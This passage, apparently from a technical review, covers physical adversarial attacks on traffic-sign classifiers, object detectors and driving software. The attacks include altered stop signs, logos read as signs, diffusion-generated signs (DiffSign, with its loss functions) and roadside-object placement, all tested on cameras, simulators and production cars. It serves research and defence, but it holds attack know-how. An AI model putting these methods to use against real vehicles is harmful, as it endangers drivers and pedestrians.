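The stationary tests used photographs of each altered sign from 15 positions between 1.5 and 12 metres away. LISA-CNN classified a stop sign with abstract black and white stickers as "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 photographs. The margin was sometimes narrow, with 37% confidence for the speed limit and 31% for the stop sign in one photograph. Stickers shaped like graffiti lettering succeeded in 10 of the 15 photographs and failed only at 3 metres or closer. Against GTSRB-CNN, the abstract stickers produced the intended label, "Speed Limit 80", in 12 of the 15 photographs.

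For the drive-by tests, the researchers mounted a phone on a car and filmed from about 76 metres away until the car had passed the sign, at up to 32 km/h. They classified every tenth frame. The stickers produced the intended label in 84.8% of these frames with LISA-CNN and 87.5% with GTSRB-CNN. A frame counted only if the network classified a clean sign correctly, so ordinary errors don't inflate the rates.

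In the sticker test, a person cropped the sign from each frame before it went to the classifier. Eykholt and colleagues later repeated the test with looser, partly random crops that still contained most of the sign. The attack's success rate for its intended label fell to 70% with LISA-CNN and 60% with GTSRB-CNN, but the networks still gave a wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively. Car software makes its own crops, which are seldom perfect. The experiment shows that a few stickers can make a classifier mislabel a stop sign despite its octagonal shape, colour and lettering, but it didn't include a detector.

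### Round logos read as road signs

*DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) used an automatic pipeline instead of the hand-made crops. A simple detector looks for circles among the edges in an image, because many European signs are round. It crops out each circle it finds and passes the crop to a classifier trained to recognize 43 kinds of German sign.

The circle finder does not distinguish road signs from round company logos. The classifier was trained only on road signs and can output only their labels, but it normally gives a logo low confidence and a label that changes from frame to frame, so the software discards the result. Sitawarin and colleagues used expectation over transformation to alter logos until the classifier gave each one the same sign label with high confidence from most views. They also made "custom signs", plain coloured discs carrying a shape or some words,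 with the colours inside the shape chosen by the computer. These are appearing attacks, because a person sees a logo or a decorated disc while the system detects a road sign.

The computer-test results in the table below show the share of attacks that produced the intended label, before and after random changes of angle, brightness and size. The drive-by column shows the share of video frames given the intended label as a car with a mounted camera approached from 25 metres away at about 16 km/h.

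| Altered object | Digital image | After random changes | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real road signs | 54.3% | 36.7% | 92.8% |
| Logos | 85.7% | 65.1% | 52.5% |
| Custom signs | 29.4% | 18.7% | 96.5% |

Custom signs did worst on a computer but best on the road because of how the printed signs were selected. Sitawarin and colleagues made 180 custom signs, 140 logos and 440 altered road signs on the computer, then printed only two of each kind, choosing ones that had held up well under the random changes. The drive-by figures therefore describe good examples of the attack rather than typical ones. This selection is reasonable, since an attacker would also pick the best example.

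The drive-by rate also excludes frames in which the circle finder missed the object. This is reasonable for an altered speed limit sign, where the attacker wants the system to mislabel a sign it has found. But it overstates the success of a false sign, which has no effect unless the system finds it. *Rogue Signs* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018), a shorter account of the same work, reports slightly different drive-by rates, including 56.6% for logos. Both papers claim rates above 90% or 95% for false signs in general, but only the custom signs reached those rates.

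The researchers also tried the attacks on a second classifier, whose internals they had not used. In computer tests, 14.3% of the logos and 3.3% of the custom signs produced the intended label. On the road, the best custom sign succeeded in 97.7% of the detected frames and the best logo in 32.7%. Both classifiers were trained on the same German pictures, which probably made the attacks easier to transfer.

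After Sitawarin and colleagues adversarially trained the main classifier on gradient-sign images, the success rate of digital attacks fell from 54.3% to 2.5% for altered road signs and from 85.7% to 11.4% for altered logos. The training images were all road signs, which may be why the network resisted altered signs better than altered logos.

The same paper describes a sign made with lenticular printing, the technique behind postcards whose picture changes as they tilt. A driver and a camera look at the sign from different heights, so each could see a different picture. Sitawarin and colleagues photographed three such signs indoors from three heights, and the classifier correctly named the picture facing the camera each time. Because the attack relies on the camera's position rather than a classifier error, training a better classifier would not help against it.

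### The dispute over detectors

In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues replied to the sticker attack of Eykholt and colleagues with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran the altered stop signs through two ordinary detectors, YOLO and the two-stage Faster R-CNN, and both still found stop signs. Lu and colleagues argued that attacking a detector is a different and harder task.

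A classifier receives one crop with the sign in the middle. A detector considers many overlapping boxes of different sizes and positions, and it reports a stop sign if even one box scores high enough. An attacker therefore has to keep the score too low in every box, and the boxes shift as the car moves.

The sceptics Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) soon weakened their own case with *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, published that December. They looked for a pattern that would lower the highest stop-sign score in any box, averaged over frames from 12 videos of a car approaching stop signs. Three patterns reliably fooled Faster R-CNN when digitally pasted into other videos, and they also worked on YOLO unchanged.

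They then printed all three, stuck them to a real stop sign and drove past. Two of the printed signs fooled Faster R-CNN only occasionally. The detector missed the third, which carried a much more extreme pattern, but Lu and colleagues warned that the sign's low contrast with the tree behind it may have contributed. They had shown that a printed sign could fool a detector, but the change to the sign was very conspicuous.

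In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) found that result unsatisfactory because even a person might have struggled to see the sign against the tree. Their own attack on Faster R-CNN combined expectation over transformation with a loss averaged over the detector's proposed boxes. They altered only the red part of the sign, not the white lettering, so that people would still read STOP.

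Researchers printed three posters of altered stop signs, designed to make the detector see a person, a sports ball, or anything except a stop sign. In 15 indoor photographs taken from 1.5 to 12 metres, the detector reported a person for the first poster 87% of the time. It failed to rank "stop sign" first 93% of the time for the person and sports-ball posters and 73% for the third. Fainter versions had much lower rates, between 13% and 53%, and the researchers didn't test them outdoors.

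ShapeShifter tested its altered stop sign posters by driving towards them in a car park at 8 to 24 km/h, starting about 60 metres away, with a real stop sign beside each one as a control. The detector found the real sign in every frame. It recognised the poster aimed at "person" as a stop sign in 1 of 405 frames, and the other two posters in none of 445 and none of 367. In most frames it detected nothing at all where the poster stood. The posters almost always kept the detector from recognising a stop sign, but the one aimed at "sports ball" was only partly successful at producing its intended label, which appeared in 36% of its frames.

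Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) also answered the sceptics in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, which adapted the sticker method to YOLO v2. The new loss was the highest stop-sign score in any box, much as in the attack by Lu and colleagues. During optimisation, they digitally placed the sign at random positions in the scene because they had noticed that earlier patterns stopped working as soon as the sign moved to another part of the image.

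They filmed each sign, starting about 9 metres away and continuing until it left the picture, and counted the frames in which the detector missed it. They then ran the videos through Faster R-CNN to measure how well the attack transferred to that detector.

| Altered stop sign | Detector | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Two stickers | YOLO v2 | 85.0% | 63.5% |
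| Poster over the whole sign | Faster R-CNN (transfer) | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Two stickers | Faster R-CNN (transfer) | 58.9% | 18.9% |

Outdoor light and movement weakened every version, and the transferred ones most. Even the transfer figures may overstate the attack's success, because Faster R-CNN reported only objects with a confidence of at least 80% in this test. A stop sign found with 75% confidence therefore counted as hidden, whereas Chen and colleagues counted any detection above 30%. The study also doesn't report how often the detector missed an unaltered sign in the same videos, so it is hard to tell how many of the misses were ordinary errors.

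ShapeShifter's posters transferred poorly too. The researchers tested the indoor photographs on seven other detectors trained on the same images as the attacked one. Six of them found a stop sign in all 15 photographs of the untargeted poster, and the seventh found one in 12. The person poster worked better against some detectors. One found a stop sign in only a single photograph, while another found it in all 15.

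The two sides were partly answering different questions. Lu and colleagues had shown that attacks built for one view, or for a classifier, tend to fail against a detector in a moving car. That finding still stands, but it couldn't show that no attack would succeed, and a single working sign was enough to refute that stronger claim. Later tests produced several such signs, though each worked best on the detector whose internals the attackers had used. An attacker who doesn't know which detector a car uses faces a situation closer to the one Lu and colleagues described.

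YOLO v2 still detected the stop sign in 59 of 215 outdoor frames of Eykholt and colleagues' adversarial poster. They argue that a real system would go by the majority of frames, so the attack would succeed, but a car that stores the locations of detected objects might still display the stop sign. ShapeShifter hides the sign in nearly every frame, so such a car would have far fewer detections to store.

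Eykholt and colleagues also tried an appearing attack. They put several copies of a printed sticker on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within about 3 metres. YOLO v2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. The researchers call the results preliminary.

### Graffiti, faded paint and shadows

Some altered signs look like the worn or defaced signs that drivers pass every day. Eykholt and colleagues made stickers that imitate graffiti, and in another test they imitated worn paint. They restricted the change to the arrow on a right-turn warning sign and heavily penalized large changes, which made the arrow look faded. They computed the change using LISA-CNN's internals, printed the altered sign as a poster and photographed it from the same 15 positions.

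LISA-CNN labelled the right-turn sign "Stop", as the attack intended, in 11 of the 15 photographs. It labelled the sign "Added Lane" in three others and "Yield" in one. Its confidence was low, between 13% and 52%, so a car that ignores uncertain readings might drop the sign without displaying a false stop. Missing a warning sign is the milder failure, but the driver would still get no warning.

A driver would probably read a faded arrow without difficulty, which makes the attack a semantic adversarial input. It is less certain that drivers would read every sign in these studies as easily. Chen and colleagues think people would notice their posters but wouldn't be fooled by them, and Eykholt and colleagues expect people to dismiss the stickers as vandalism. None of these studies tested this with participants.

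Researchers have also tried shadows and fallen leaves instead of printed patterns. Eykholt and colleagues found that their printed attack on YOLO v2 failed when distance, poor light or a sharp angle left only the sign's shape, general colour and lettering visible. Fine patterns disappear first, so a shadow, which is coarse, should survive distance better than printed noise. But an attacker can choose only a shadow's outline and darkness, not the colour of every dot as in printing, and a natural shadow moves with the sun.

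Ordinary damage alone doesn't seem to fool a detector, at least for stop signs. Chen and colleagues chose four COCO photographs of unusual stop signs, with graffiti or stickers, lettering in another language, or weather covering part of the sign. Faster R-CNN detected all four, three with 99% confidence and one with 64%. Four hand-picked pictures can't give an error rate, and the detector had been trained on COCO. But the results suggest that the computed pattern matters, not just the presence of stickers.

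A better test of whether the computation matters would compare a computed sticker with a random one of the same size in the same place. The stop sign studies compared altered signs with clean signs or with nothing, so they don't separate the effect of the computation from the effect of covering part of the sign. The logo experiment by Sitawarin and colleagues comes closest to this test. They put the original logos through the same random changes as the altered ones, and the originals received low confidence and inconsistent labels.

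Distance caused more misses than many of the attacks. Lu and colleagues first ran YOLO on 100 unaltered photographs of stop signs that they had taken from a car in normal driving. It found only 30% of the signs, mainly because many were far away and small in the picture. After the researchers altered the image files, it found between 0% and 8%.

### Few signs and close cameras

The rates in these studies come from very few objects. A hundred photographs of one turtle give good evidence about that turtle but little about how often such turtles can be made. Likewise, each drive-by figure for the stop signs comes from one or two printed signs and a handful of runs. Successive frames of one video are also nearly identical, so 400 frames amount to far fewer than 400 independent trials.

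Even the perfect scores are uncertain. The abstract stickers fooled LISA-CNN in all 15 photographs, but if the photographs were independent, stickers that failed 18% of the time would still produce that result about one time in twenty.

The stationary tests were also all done within 12 metres of the sign. On the Qualcomm camera, a stop sign would be about 170 pixels wide at 12 metres but only 20 pixels wide at 100 metres, where that system starts to treat signs as relevant. At 32 km/h, a car covers the last 12 metres in 1.4 seconds. The drive-by tests started 25 to 76 metres away, but were done at low speed on straight approaches. Chen and colleagues had not included steep viewing angles in the optimisation, and the detector recognised all three of their posters as stop signs at 60 degrees from 1.5 metres.

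Eykholt's and Sitawarin's groups trained their own sign classifiers on public data sets, while the detector tests used downloaded models already trained on the 80 everyday categories of COCO. COCO has a category for stop signs but none for speed limits, so these tests don't show whether a detector would confuse one limit with another. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that COCO's categories are a poor match for driving, asking why a safety system would "care to detecting sports balls". A car maker's detector is trained on different images and reports different categories.

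YOLO v2, Faster R-CNN and these small classifiers are also old now. The attacks' objective is less tied to particular networks, since it requires only a loss and a set of views to average over. Wang and colleagues have since tried printed attacks on production cars.

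## Comparisons of what people see and what networks see

The printed-sign studies of 2017 and 2018 recorded a network's output for an altered sign but relied on the researchers' judgement of what people would see. In *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023) tested both networks and people. Without using stickers or optimisation, they asked an image generator for a stop sign of the wrong shape or colour, then checked whether detectors and people still identified the result as a stop sign.

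### Stop signs with a cue missing

The generators were diffusion models, which make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps, guided by a text prompt. Sato and colleagues kept the words "stop sign" in every prompt but contradicted one or more cues. They asked for a square sign, a blue one, one with another word in place of STOP, or one with a pattern painted across it. They made 50 pictures for each of 16 combinations of cues, or 800 stop signs per generator. They call this method the natural denoising diffusion attack. They repeated it with fire hydrants and horses, and their data set has since grown to 45,820 pictures in 15 categories.

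Five detectors trained on COCO then examined the pictures. A picture counted as detected if the detector found at least one stop sign with a confidence of 0.5 or more. For the human side, 82 people in the United States answered online whether each picture contained a stop sign. They saw only three pictures per prompt from DeepFloyd IF, the generator whose signs the detectors recognised most often. (They also saw pictures from an older kind of generator, but hardly anyone recognised a stop sign in those even when no cue was missing.)

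| Cue contradicted in the prompt | Detected, average of five detectors | People who said yes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 56% |
| Shape | 66% | 19% |
| Colour | 88% | 11% |
| Lettering | 88% | 7% |
| Plain surface | 82% | 25% |
| All four | 32% | 8% |

Changing the lettering affected people most but had little effect on the detectors. A wrong shape reduced detection most, including in pictures from Stable Diffusion 2, where it halved the detection rate from 74% to 37%. In pictures from DALL-E 2, a painted pattern reduced detection more than a wrong shape did. So these detectors do use a sign's outline, which fits the outline attacks better than it fits a simple texture bias. Results also varied widely between the detectors averaged in the bottom row, with YOLOv3 finding a stop sign in 60% of those pictures and YOLOv5 in none.

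Sato and colleagues summarise the lettering row by saying that detectors recognise 88% of the signs while 93% of people do not. The two figures come from different sets of pictures. The researchers tested the detectors on all 50 but showed people only three, picked from those that fooled at least one detector.

The 93% also needs a baseline. Only 65% of participants said yes to photographs of real stop signs, and only 56% to generated signs with nothing missing. Many of the "no" answers probably meant that the picture looked fake, because the questionnaire was titled "AI Images' Realism Survey" and showed the real photographs first. This problem affects every row of the table, so the fall from 56% to 7% is a better measure than the 93% of how much the lettering matters to people.

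### What the detectors might be responding to

Sato and colleagues suspect that the generators reproduce non-robust features, which are regularities in photographs that help a network predict the label but mean nothing to people. They tested this with two ResNet-50 classifiers, one trained on ordinary crops of COCO photographs and the other on crops processed to remove such features. Each classifier correctly labelled 93% of the generated stop signs that had all four cues. When all four were missing, the ordinary classifier still labelled 78% of the pictures as stop signs, and the other labelled 61% that way.

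The gap is in the predicted direction, but 61% is high for a classifier that supposedly can't use the hidden features. Much of the response must have another cause, perhaps that a flat board on a post looks like a sign. Both classifiers also had to choose among COCO's categories, which include no road sign except the stop sign. The same test on horses gave no usable result, because the classifier trained on processed pictures couldn't recognise even the ordinary generated horses.

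Another possible cause is that the generators and detectors learned from the same photographs. To check, the researchers split three collections of small images into random halves, then trained a generator on one half and a classifier on either the same half or the other. The classifier's accuracy on the generated images differed by at most 4 percentage points between the two cases, so memorised pictures are an unlikely cause. But random halves of one collection have the same statistics, so the test can't rule out that generators and detectors learn the same patterns from the way people photograph stop signs.

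### From the screen to the street

The researchers also printed 11 pictures and showed them to the windscreen camera of a Tesla Model 3. Eight of them (73%) made a stop sign appear on the car's screen, although nobody had optimised the pictures against the Tesla or any other system. The rate isn't typical of such pictures, because the researchers had chosen the 11 by how confidently other detectors recognised them. The effect was less robust at other distances, and Sato and colleagues think it may not pose an immediate threat to a fast-moving car.

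Sato and colleagues argue that coincidence can't explain the result, because many of the prints were blue, green or purple, or had the wrong number of sides. That seems right, but nobody measured what people saw in these particular prints. The participants had judged pictures from DeepFloyd IF, and Sato and colleagues list the only DeepFloyd print as one of the three that failed. For two of the eight that worked, the prompt was just "stop sign", so the judgement that they didn't look like one is the researchers' own.

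The earlier computer tests ran the detector on the generated picture alone. In *MAGIC*, Xing, Chung and colleagues (2024) pasted the published pictures into street photographs and, for comparison, onto a black background at the same size and position. YOLOv5 generally detected fewer stop signs in the street scenes, whichever cues the prompt had removed. Position in the scene especially affected small pictures, while the confidence for large ones hardly depended on it.

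One picture scored 0.80 in a scene where the researchers had pasted it into the sky, and went undetected in another scene. No driver would expect a stop sign in the sky, so this detector, at least, made little use of setting as a cue.

### How DiffSign makes its pictures

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, set out to make such pictures work reliably on the road. Their method, DiffSign, also starts from a diffusion model, but it uses a detector to steer what the model draws. (Two of the researchers had worked on the earlier attack.)

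The attack begins with a prompt in which some words name the target sign, some describe its normal features, and the rest ask for something a real sign wouldn't have, such as a painted ghost. A second copy, called the masked prompt, keeps only this last part. The diffusion model then draws a picture. The attack adjusts the random noise the model started from and a second input that influences the drawing, rather than the picture's pixels, so the result still looks like something an image generator would make.

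Next, if the detector finds the target sign in the picture, the method crops the picture to that part and continues with the crop alone. Without this step, the process tended to scatter small signs over the background, where they are useless to an attacker. The method then alters the crop at random and pastes it into a street photograph, so that the attack works on average over many views (expectation over transformation). A filter keeps only the *k* detection boxes that best overlap the pasted picture.

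Two loss terms then pull on the picture. The detection loss is the average, over those *k* boxes, of

max(0, *τ* − *s*)²

where *s* is the box's score for the target sign and *τ* is the detector's confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a box scoring 0.3 contributes 0.2² = 0.04, and a box scoring 0.7 contributes nothing. Once the detector is confident enough, this term no longer pushes.

The similarity loss relies on CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions together, which turns an image or a text into a list of numbers so that matching pairs point in nearly the same direction. The loss is

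1 − cos(*E*(*X*), *E*(*ρ*))

Here *X* is the picture in its scene, *ρ* is the masked prompt, and *E* is CLIP's encoding of each. The similarity loss is small when the encoding of the picture is close to that of "a painted ghost". Since the masked prompt doesn't mention a stop sign, this term works against drawing one. The method minimises the similarity loss plus the detection loss weighted by *λ*.

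The last component is style control. An attacker can start from the noise that would reproduce a chosen reference picture, such as a drawing, and the result will resemble it. The attacker can also start from a picture of a real sign and change part of its description, such as replacing the number on a speed-limit sign with a robot. Style control matters most for signs that the image generator has barely learned. On Chinese speed-limit signs, the success rate in computer tests was 14.6% without style control and 82.5% with the second method.

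Ma and colleagues also removed the other components one at a time. Without the detection loss, almost no attacks worked (0.9% for stop signs). Without the similarity loss, the success rate for stop signs rose from 82.2% to 88.6%, but the pictures often contained the readable word STOP. The similarity loss is there to prevent the method from drawing a stop sign, which is the easiest way to get one detected.

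### How often DiffSign worked, and on whom

The physical tests used printed posters filmed outdoors from up to 30 metres away, at several angles and in three kinds of light. Across two posters, DiffSign had an average attack success rate of 83.3%, measured as the share of video frames in which the detector reported the intended sign. The 5 km/h speed-limit poster worked in 97% to 99% of frames in every light, while the stop-sign poster worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night.

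The stop-sign poster was built against YOLOv5 but transferred well to other detectors. On a sunny day, viewed head-on, it worked in 64% of frames on YOLOv4, 81% on the more recent YOLO11 and between 94% and 100% on four others.

Ma and colleagues measured the 15.3% success rate for the older attack in a computer test, where they pasted pictures into 1,000 random scenes and averaged the results over eight detectors. The matching figure for DiffSign is 82.7%, not 83.3%. The pictures in this test were at most 150 pixels wide, which probably explains much of the drop from Sato's rates. Xing had already found that small pictures in real scenes are less reliable.

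The 15.3% covers only the older attack's pictures without the word STOP. Pictures with the word reached 45.8%, and people were also more likely to take them for real signs. In an online study, 121 participants judged whether each picture contained "a real" sign of the given type. They said yes to 90% of ordinary signs, 68% of the older attack's pictures with STOP on them, 26% of those without it and 21% of DiffSign's. In their list of challenges for DiffSign, Ma and colleagues attribute the 68% to the older attack in general. This is unfair to Sato and colleagues, whose main result was about signs with a different word.

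A picture that most people take for a real stop sign doesn't qualify as an appearing attack, because an adversarial input is one that the network and people see differently. If someone put up such a picture by the road, human drivers would stop at it too, so it would reveal no weakness in the network. A score that counts these pictures as successes therefore overstates how well the attack works.

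The difference between DiffSign's 21% human recognition rate and the 26% for the older attack without lettering is within the uncertainty of a study this size, but DiffSign has a far higher detection rate. Asked whether each picture was likely to appear in daily life, 41% of participants said yes for DiffSign and 18% for the older attack, so most people still found DiffSign's pictures odd.

In a further test, 100 people judged DiffSign pictures that each lacked one cue. People's recognition was lowest without the lettering (19%), followed by colour (28%), shape (35%) and the plain surface (37%), the same order as in Sato's study. The detectors again did best without the lettering (82%) and worst without the right shape (62%). The agreement is reassuring, but DiffSign had optimised these pictures to be detected, so the detector figures aren't a clean measure of how much each cue matters to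 a detector.

Ma and colleagues also tested DiffSign against three programs that look for suspicious patches before the detector runs, and it still succeeded 83%, 58% and 44% of the time. The program that held it to 44% also made the detector miss 96% of genuine signs, so it was useless in practice. A fourth defence, which compares a picture's apparent meaning with the network's label, caught the DiffSign pictures without text but missed some with text, even where people might not be able to read it.

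### Two production cars and a simulated one

Ma and colleagues then drove two production cars from different brands past the posters, ten times for each combination of car, sign and position, while an experimenter in the back seat watched the display. One of the cars couldn't recognise stop signs, so the team tested a 5 km/h limit and a children-crossing warning instead.

The success rate was 97%, described as an overall rate in the section on this test and as "up to 97%" in the conclusion. It must be the overall rate, because each scenario had ten runs and a single scenario's rate could only be a multiple of 10%. One failure in 30 runs would give 96.7%. The 97% is the share of drives on which the sign appeared on the display, so it can't be compared with the 83.3%, which is a share of frames. Ma and colleagues report the human answers as one figure for DiffSign, without separate rates for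 the posters shown to the cars.

In simulated driving, a car with a research driving system stopped for the DiffSign stop sign in all ten trials. It never stopped for the older attack's pictures, with or without the word STOP, or for those from a third attack that alters individual pixels. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the distance at which each attack works. In outdoor footage, the pixel-based attack fooled the detector it was designed to fool only from about 15 metres away, while DiffSign worked from 30. A car that first detects a stop sign at 15 metres may have too little time to react.

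### What drivers make of an attack

The studies so far asked people about a sign, but Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023), in *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, asked 100 American car owners what they thought an automated car would do. The pictures showed a clean stop sign, a ShapeShifter version of it, a clean road, and a road with a dirt-like patch that disrupts lane detection. Participants weren't told that the altered pictures showed attacks. They rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the picture showed a stop sign (or clear lane lines), that the car's software would recognise it, and that each kind of driver would cope.

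Participants gave lower ratings for the altered pictures than for the clean ones, including when they rated what they themselves saw. The ShapeShifter sign therefore makes people somewhat less certain, although its designers had only assumed that people would still read it. Participants trusted the software less than they trusted human drivers, but their average rating of the software was above the midpoint of 4 even for the altered pictures. They were more confident about the dirty road than about the sign.

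Each participant then watched an 11-second video of a simulated attack. In one, the car failed to recognise the stop sign and overshot it. Of the 57 people who saw it, 54 said the car had stopped at the sign, and only three mentioned that something was wrong with the sign. In the other video, the car swerved into an oncoming truck. Of the 43 people who saw it, 28 blamed the software, and several mistook the patch for ice. Neither group thought an attack was likely.

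The sign video may have been hard to judge because the sign's size and angle could have hidden the alteration. Zhang and colleagues also point out that human drivers commonly overshoot stop signs. But the result matters for driver assistance, where a person is supposed to catch the software's mistakes. People could see that the sign looked odd when they studied a photograph of it, but almost nobody connected that oddness with the car's behaviour in a moving scene. Many participants asked for an alert, or for the car to show which signs it had detected.

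### Online answers and drivers at speed

Someone answering an online questionnaire can look at a picture for as long as they like, and the question tells them which sign to look for. A driver at 50 km/h covers the 30 metres used in the DiffSign tests in just over two seconds, while also watching the traffic. These differences could bias the results in either direction.

The online studies probably exaggerate the importance of lettering. A word on a screen is easy to read, but on the road a driver can make out a red octagon well before the word on it. A picture with the right shape and colour but the wrong word might therefore make some drivers slow down, even though only 7% of Sato's participants accepted such pictures. But drivers can also see the setting, which the online pictures largely lacked. They will probably ignore the same picture on the back of a van or on a billboard without thinking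 about its lettering.

The two user studies also got different results for ordinary signs. When asked much the same question, 65% of Sato's participants and 90% of Ma's said yes to genuine signs. The percentages therefore can't be compared across the studies, and they don't estimate how many drivers would brake. Comparisons between cues within each study are much more reliable. A driving simulator would be a better test, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, because it records whether people brake rather than what they say about a picture.

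### When the network's answer is a reasonable guess

People and detectors in these studies had different tasks. Participants judged whether the picture contained a real stop sign. A COCO detector reports whichever of its categories fits well enough, and it has no category for a blue imitation of a stop sign. For a blue octagon with STOP on it, "stop sign" is arguably the best label on the list, and many people would probably choose it too if given the same list. In the cue-conflict experiments of Geirhos and colleagues, people and networks did choose from the same categories, which makes that comparison fairer.

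The measured gap between people and detectors is therefore widest for pictures that lack only one cue, but those are also the cases where the detector's answer is easiest to defend. Pictures that contradict all four cues are better evidence of a real difference in perception. Fewer of them fool the detectors (32% in Sato's test with DeepFloyd IF and 54% in Ma's), but when they do, hardly anyone would call the detector's answer reasonable.

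Braking for a blue octagon on a fast road is a mistake, whatever categories the detector had to choose from. A detector trained to reject imitations might avoid it. Errors on speed limit signs are harder to excuse. If someone replaces the number on a sign with a robot, the red ring still makes "some kind of speed limit" a sensible guess, but a system that displays a 5 has reported a number that isn't there.

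## Experiments in simulated driving

Most tests described so far ran a network on photographs or recorded video, where the network's output doesn't affect the next frame. In a closed-loop test, the output controls the steering or the brakes, and the camera takes its next picture from the car's new position. An error can grow, because a car that has drifted left gets an unfamiliar view of the road. It can also fade if the new view makes the network steer back.

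Testing misled cars on real roads is dangerous, so researchers use simulators, which compute the car's motion and the pictures its camera would take. They test two kinds of system. Modular software, such as Baidu's Apollo, detects and tracks objects and then plans a path. An end-to-end network turns the camera picture directly into driving commands or a path.

### Hidden stop signs and the braking distance

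Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether published sign-hiding attacks make a car run a stop sign. They printed altered signs from three such attacks, including the stickers that Eykholt and colleagues designed for YOLO v2. They filmed each sign at the roadside from 45 metres down to 4 and measured how often a detector found it in each stretch of road. In the simulator, they randomly deleted the stop sign from the detector's output to match those rates. The rest of the software was a standard tracker, Apollo's planner, and ordinary steering and speed controllers.

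No attack made the car cross the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h), although the most effective one had a per-frame success rate of 71.2%. The attacks worked mostly at long range. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to brake, and under one attack YOLOv3 still detected the stop sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. Apollo's tracker deletes an object after six missed frames in a row. If each frame has a 10% chance of a miss, the chance of six in a row is one in a million.

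The 71.2% also overstates the effect of the stickers, since a clean sign would score about 66% by the same calculation. Both figures are averages over nine stretches of road, and YOLO v2 found no stop sign beyond 25 metres, with or without stickers. Between 10 and 15 metres, the detector found the sign with stickers slightly more often than the clean one.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the car's motion. Earlier attackers had used expectation over transformation with every sign size equally likely. But a sign of width *L* at distance *D* appears *s* = *fL*/*D* pixels wide, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. At constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has a given size is proportional to 1/*s*², so small sizes are much more common. The new attacks use this distribution and concentrate on distances between the farthest point at which the detector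 can find the sign and the last point at which the car can still stop.

With both changes, the share of runs in which the car crossed the line rose from zero to about 70% on average. Either change alone raised it to between 20% and 28%. The redesigned attack on YOLOv5 succeeded in all ten runs at 35 mph and eight of ten at 30 mph. At 25 mph it succeeded in only one of ten, and only after a further adjustment, because a slower car can brake closer to the sign.

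The original result of zero depends on the settings. With gentler braking and a tracker that drops objects sooner, one of the older attacks made the car run the sign in half of the runs at 35 mph. An older attack that hides pedestrians with a printed T-shirt caused collisions in 47% of runs on average, and the redesigned version in 82%. The simulation also deleted the sign at random, frame by frame. Real misses tend to occur in consecutive frames, so the simulation probably makes it too hard for an attack to outlast the tracker. But hiding a sign from a car with spatial memorisation should be even harder. Appearing attacks don't have to outlast a tracker, which fits DiffSign's success in simulated driving.

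### Bins and benches in permitted places

A car can also break a traffic law when every sign and signal is intact. *Natural Adversaries* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes TrashFuzz, a program that moves ordinary roadside objects, such as bins, benches, trees and hydrants, until the simulated car commits a violation. The experiments ran the driving software Apollo 7.0 in the simulator LGSVL, which the stop-sign study also used.

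Each object has a type, a position and a rotation, and its placement must satisfy 12 rules. The researchers took these rules from Singapore's street-works and tree-planting guidelines and the advice of three waste companies, and wrote them as formulas. Trees, for example, must stand at least 3 metres from a lamp post, and bins must not block the road. The researchers used the rules in place of human judgement about what looks normal, and did not ask drivers. Only 1.6% of random layouts with seven objects satisfied all 12 rules.

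The program searches as follows:

1. It starts with a random permitted layout and simulates a drive.
2. It changes each object in turn and simulates a drive with each new layout.
3. It scores how close each drive came to breaking a law. If the limit is 100 km/h and the car reached 90, the score is 10, and a score of zero or less counts as a violation.
4. It starts the next round from the change that had the largest effect on a score, relative to the size of the change.

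Apollo broke 15 of the 24 Chinese traffic rules that the researchers could test. An earlier tool, which moves other vehicles and pedestrians instead, had made it break 14. In most of the TrashFuzz cases, Apollo hesitated or failed to proceed. It sometimes mistook a bin for a pedestrian and waited for it to move, or mistook two nearby bins for one vehicle.

To see how much of the rule-breaking the objects caused, the researchers divided the rules into 82 possible violations and ran the search four times. Apollo committed about 20 of these violations on average with seven objects, about 13 with one, and 7 with none, so some of the 15 broken rules may be unrelated to the roadside objects.

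In the most alarming case, a layout of bins made Apollo report a red light as green. Other layouts made the car stop at a light that wasn't red. Sun and colleagues attribute both errors to an overload of the part of the software that reads traffic lights. They ran Apollo and the simulator on separate computers, kept the average delay below 0.1 seconds and reproduced each problem at least three times, but concede that they can't fully exclude effects of the test set-up. An overload might not occur on a car's own computer, whereas mistaking a bin for a pedestrian is an ordinary recognition error. In a smaller test of perception alone, the driving software Autoware also mislabelled common objects.

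### Black lines on the road

In *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, He and colleagues (2019) tested two end-to-end networks, which drive without a separate detector, in the simulator CARLA. One network had learned by imitating human driving, the other from rewards. The researchers painted black lines on the simulated roads, and some of the lines made the cars leave their lane or crash. The lines resemble skid marks, and the researchers assumed that they would confuse few human drivers.

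A single line of fixed length and width has two parameters, its position and its rotation. A pair of parallel lines adds a third, the gap between them, and two independent lines have four. With so few parameters, the attacker can try different lines and watch how the car responds, without needing the network's gradients. But each simulated drive takes 20 to 40 seconds, and covering the four-parameter case on a regular grid would require 12,960 drives.

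The extended study, *Attacking vision-based perception in end-to-end autonomous driving models* (Boloor, Garimella and colleagues, 2020), therefore used Bayesian optimisation. This method fits a statistical model to the drives so far. For every untried pattern *δ*, the model predicts a score *f*(*δ*) and how uncertain that prediction is. The next pattern to simulate is the one with the highest expected improvement over the best score so far, *y*:

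E[ max(0, *f*(*δ*) − *y*) ]

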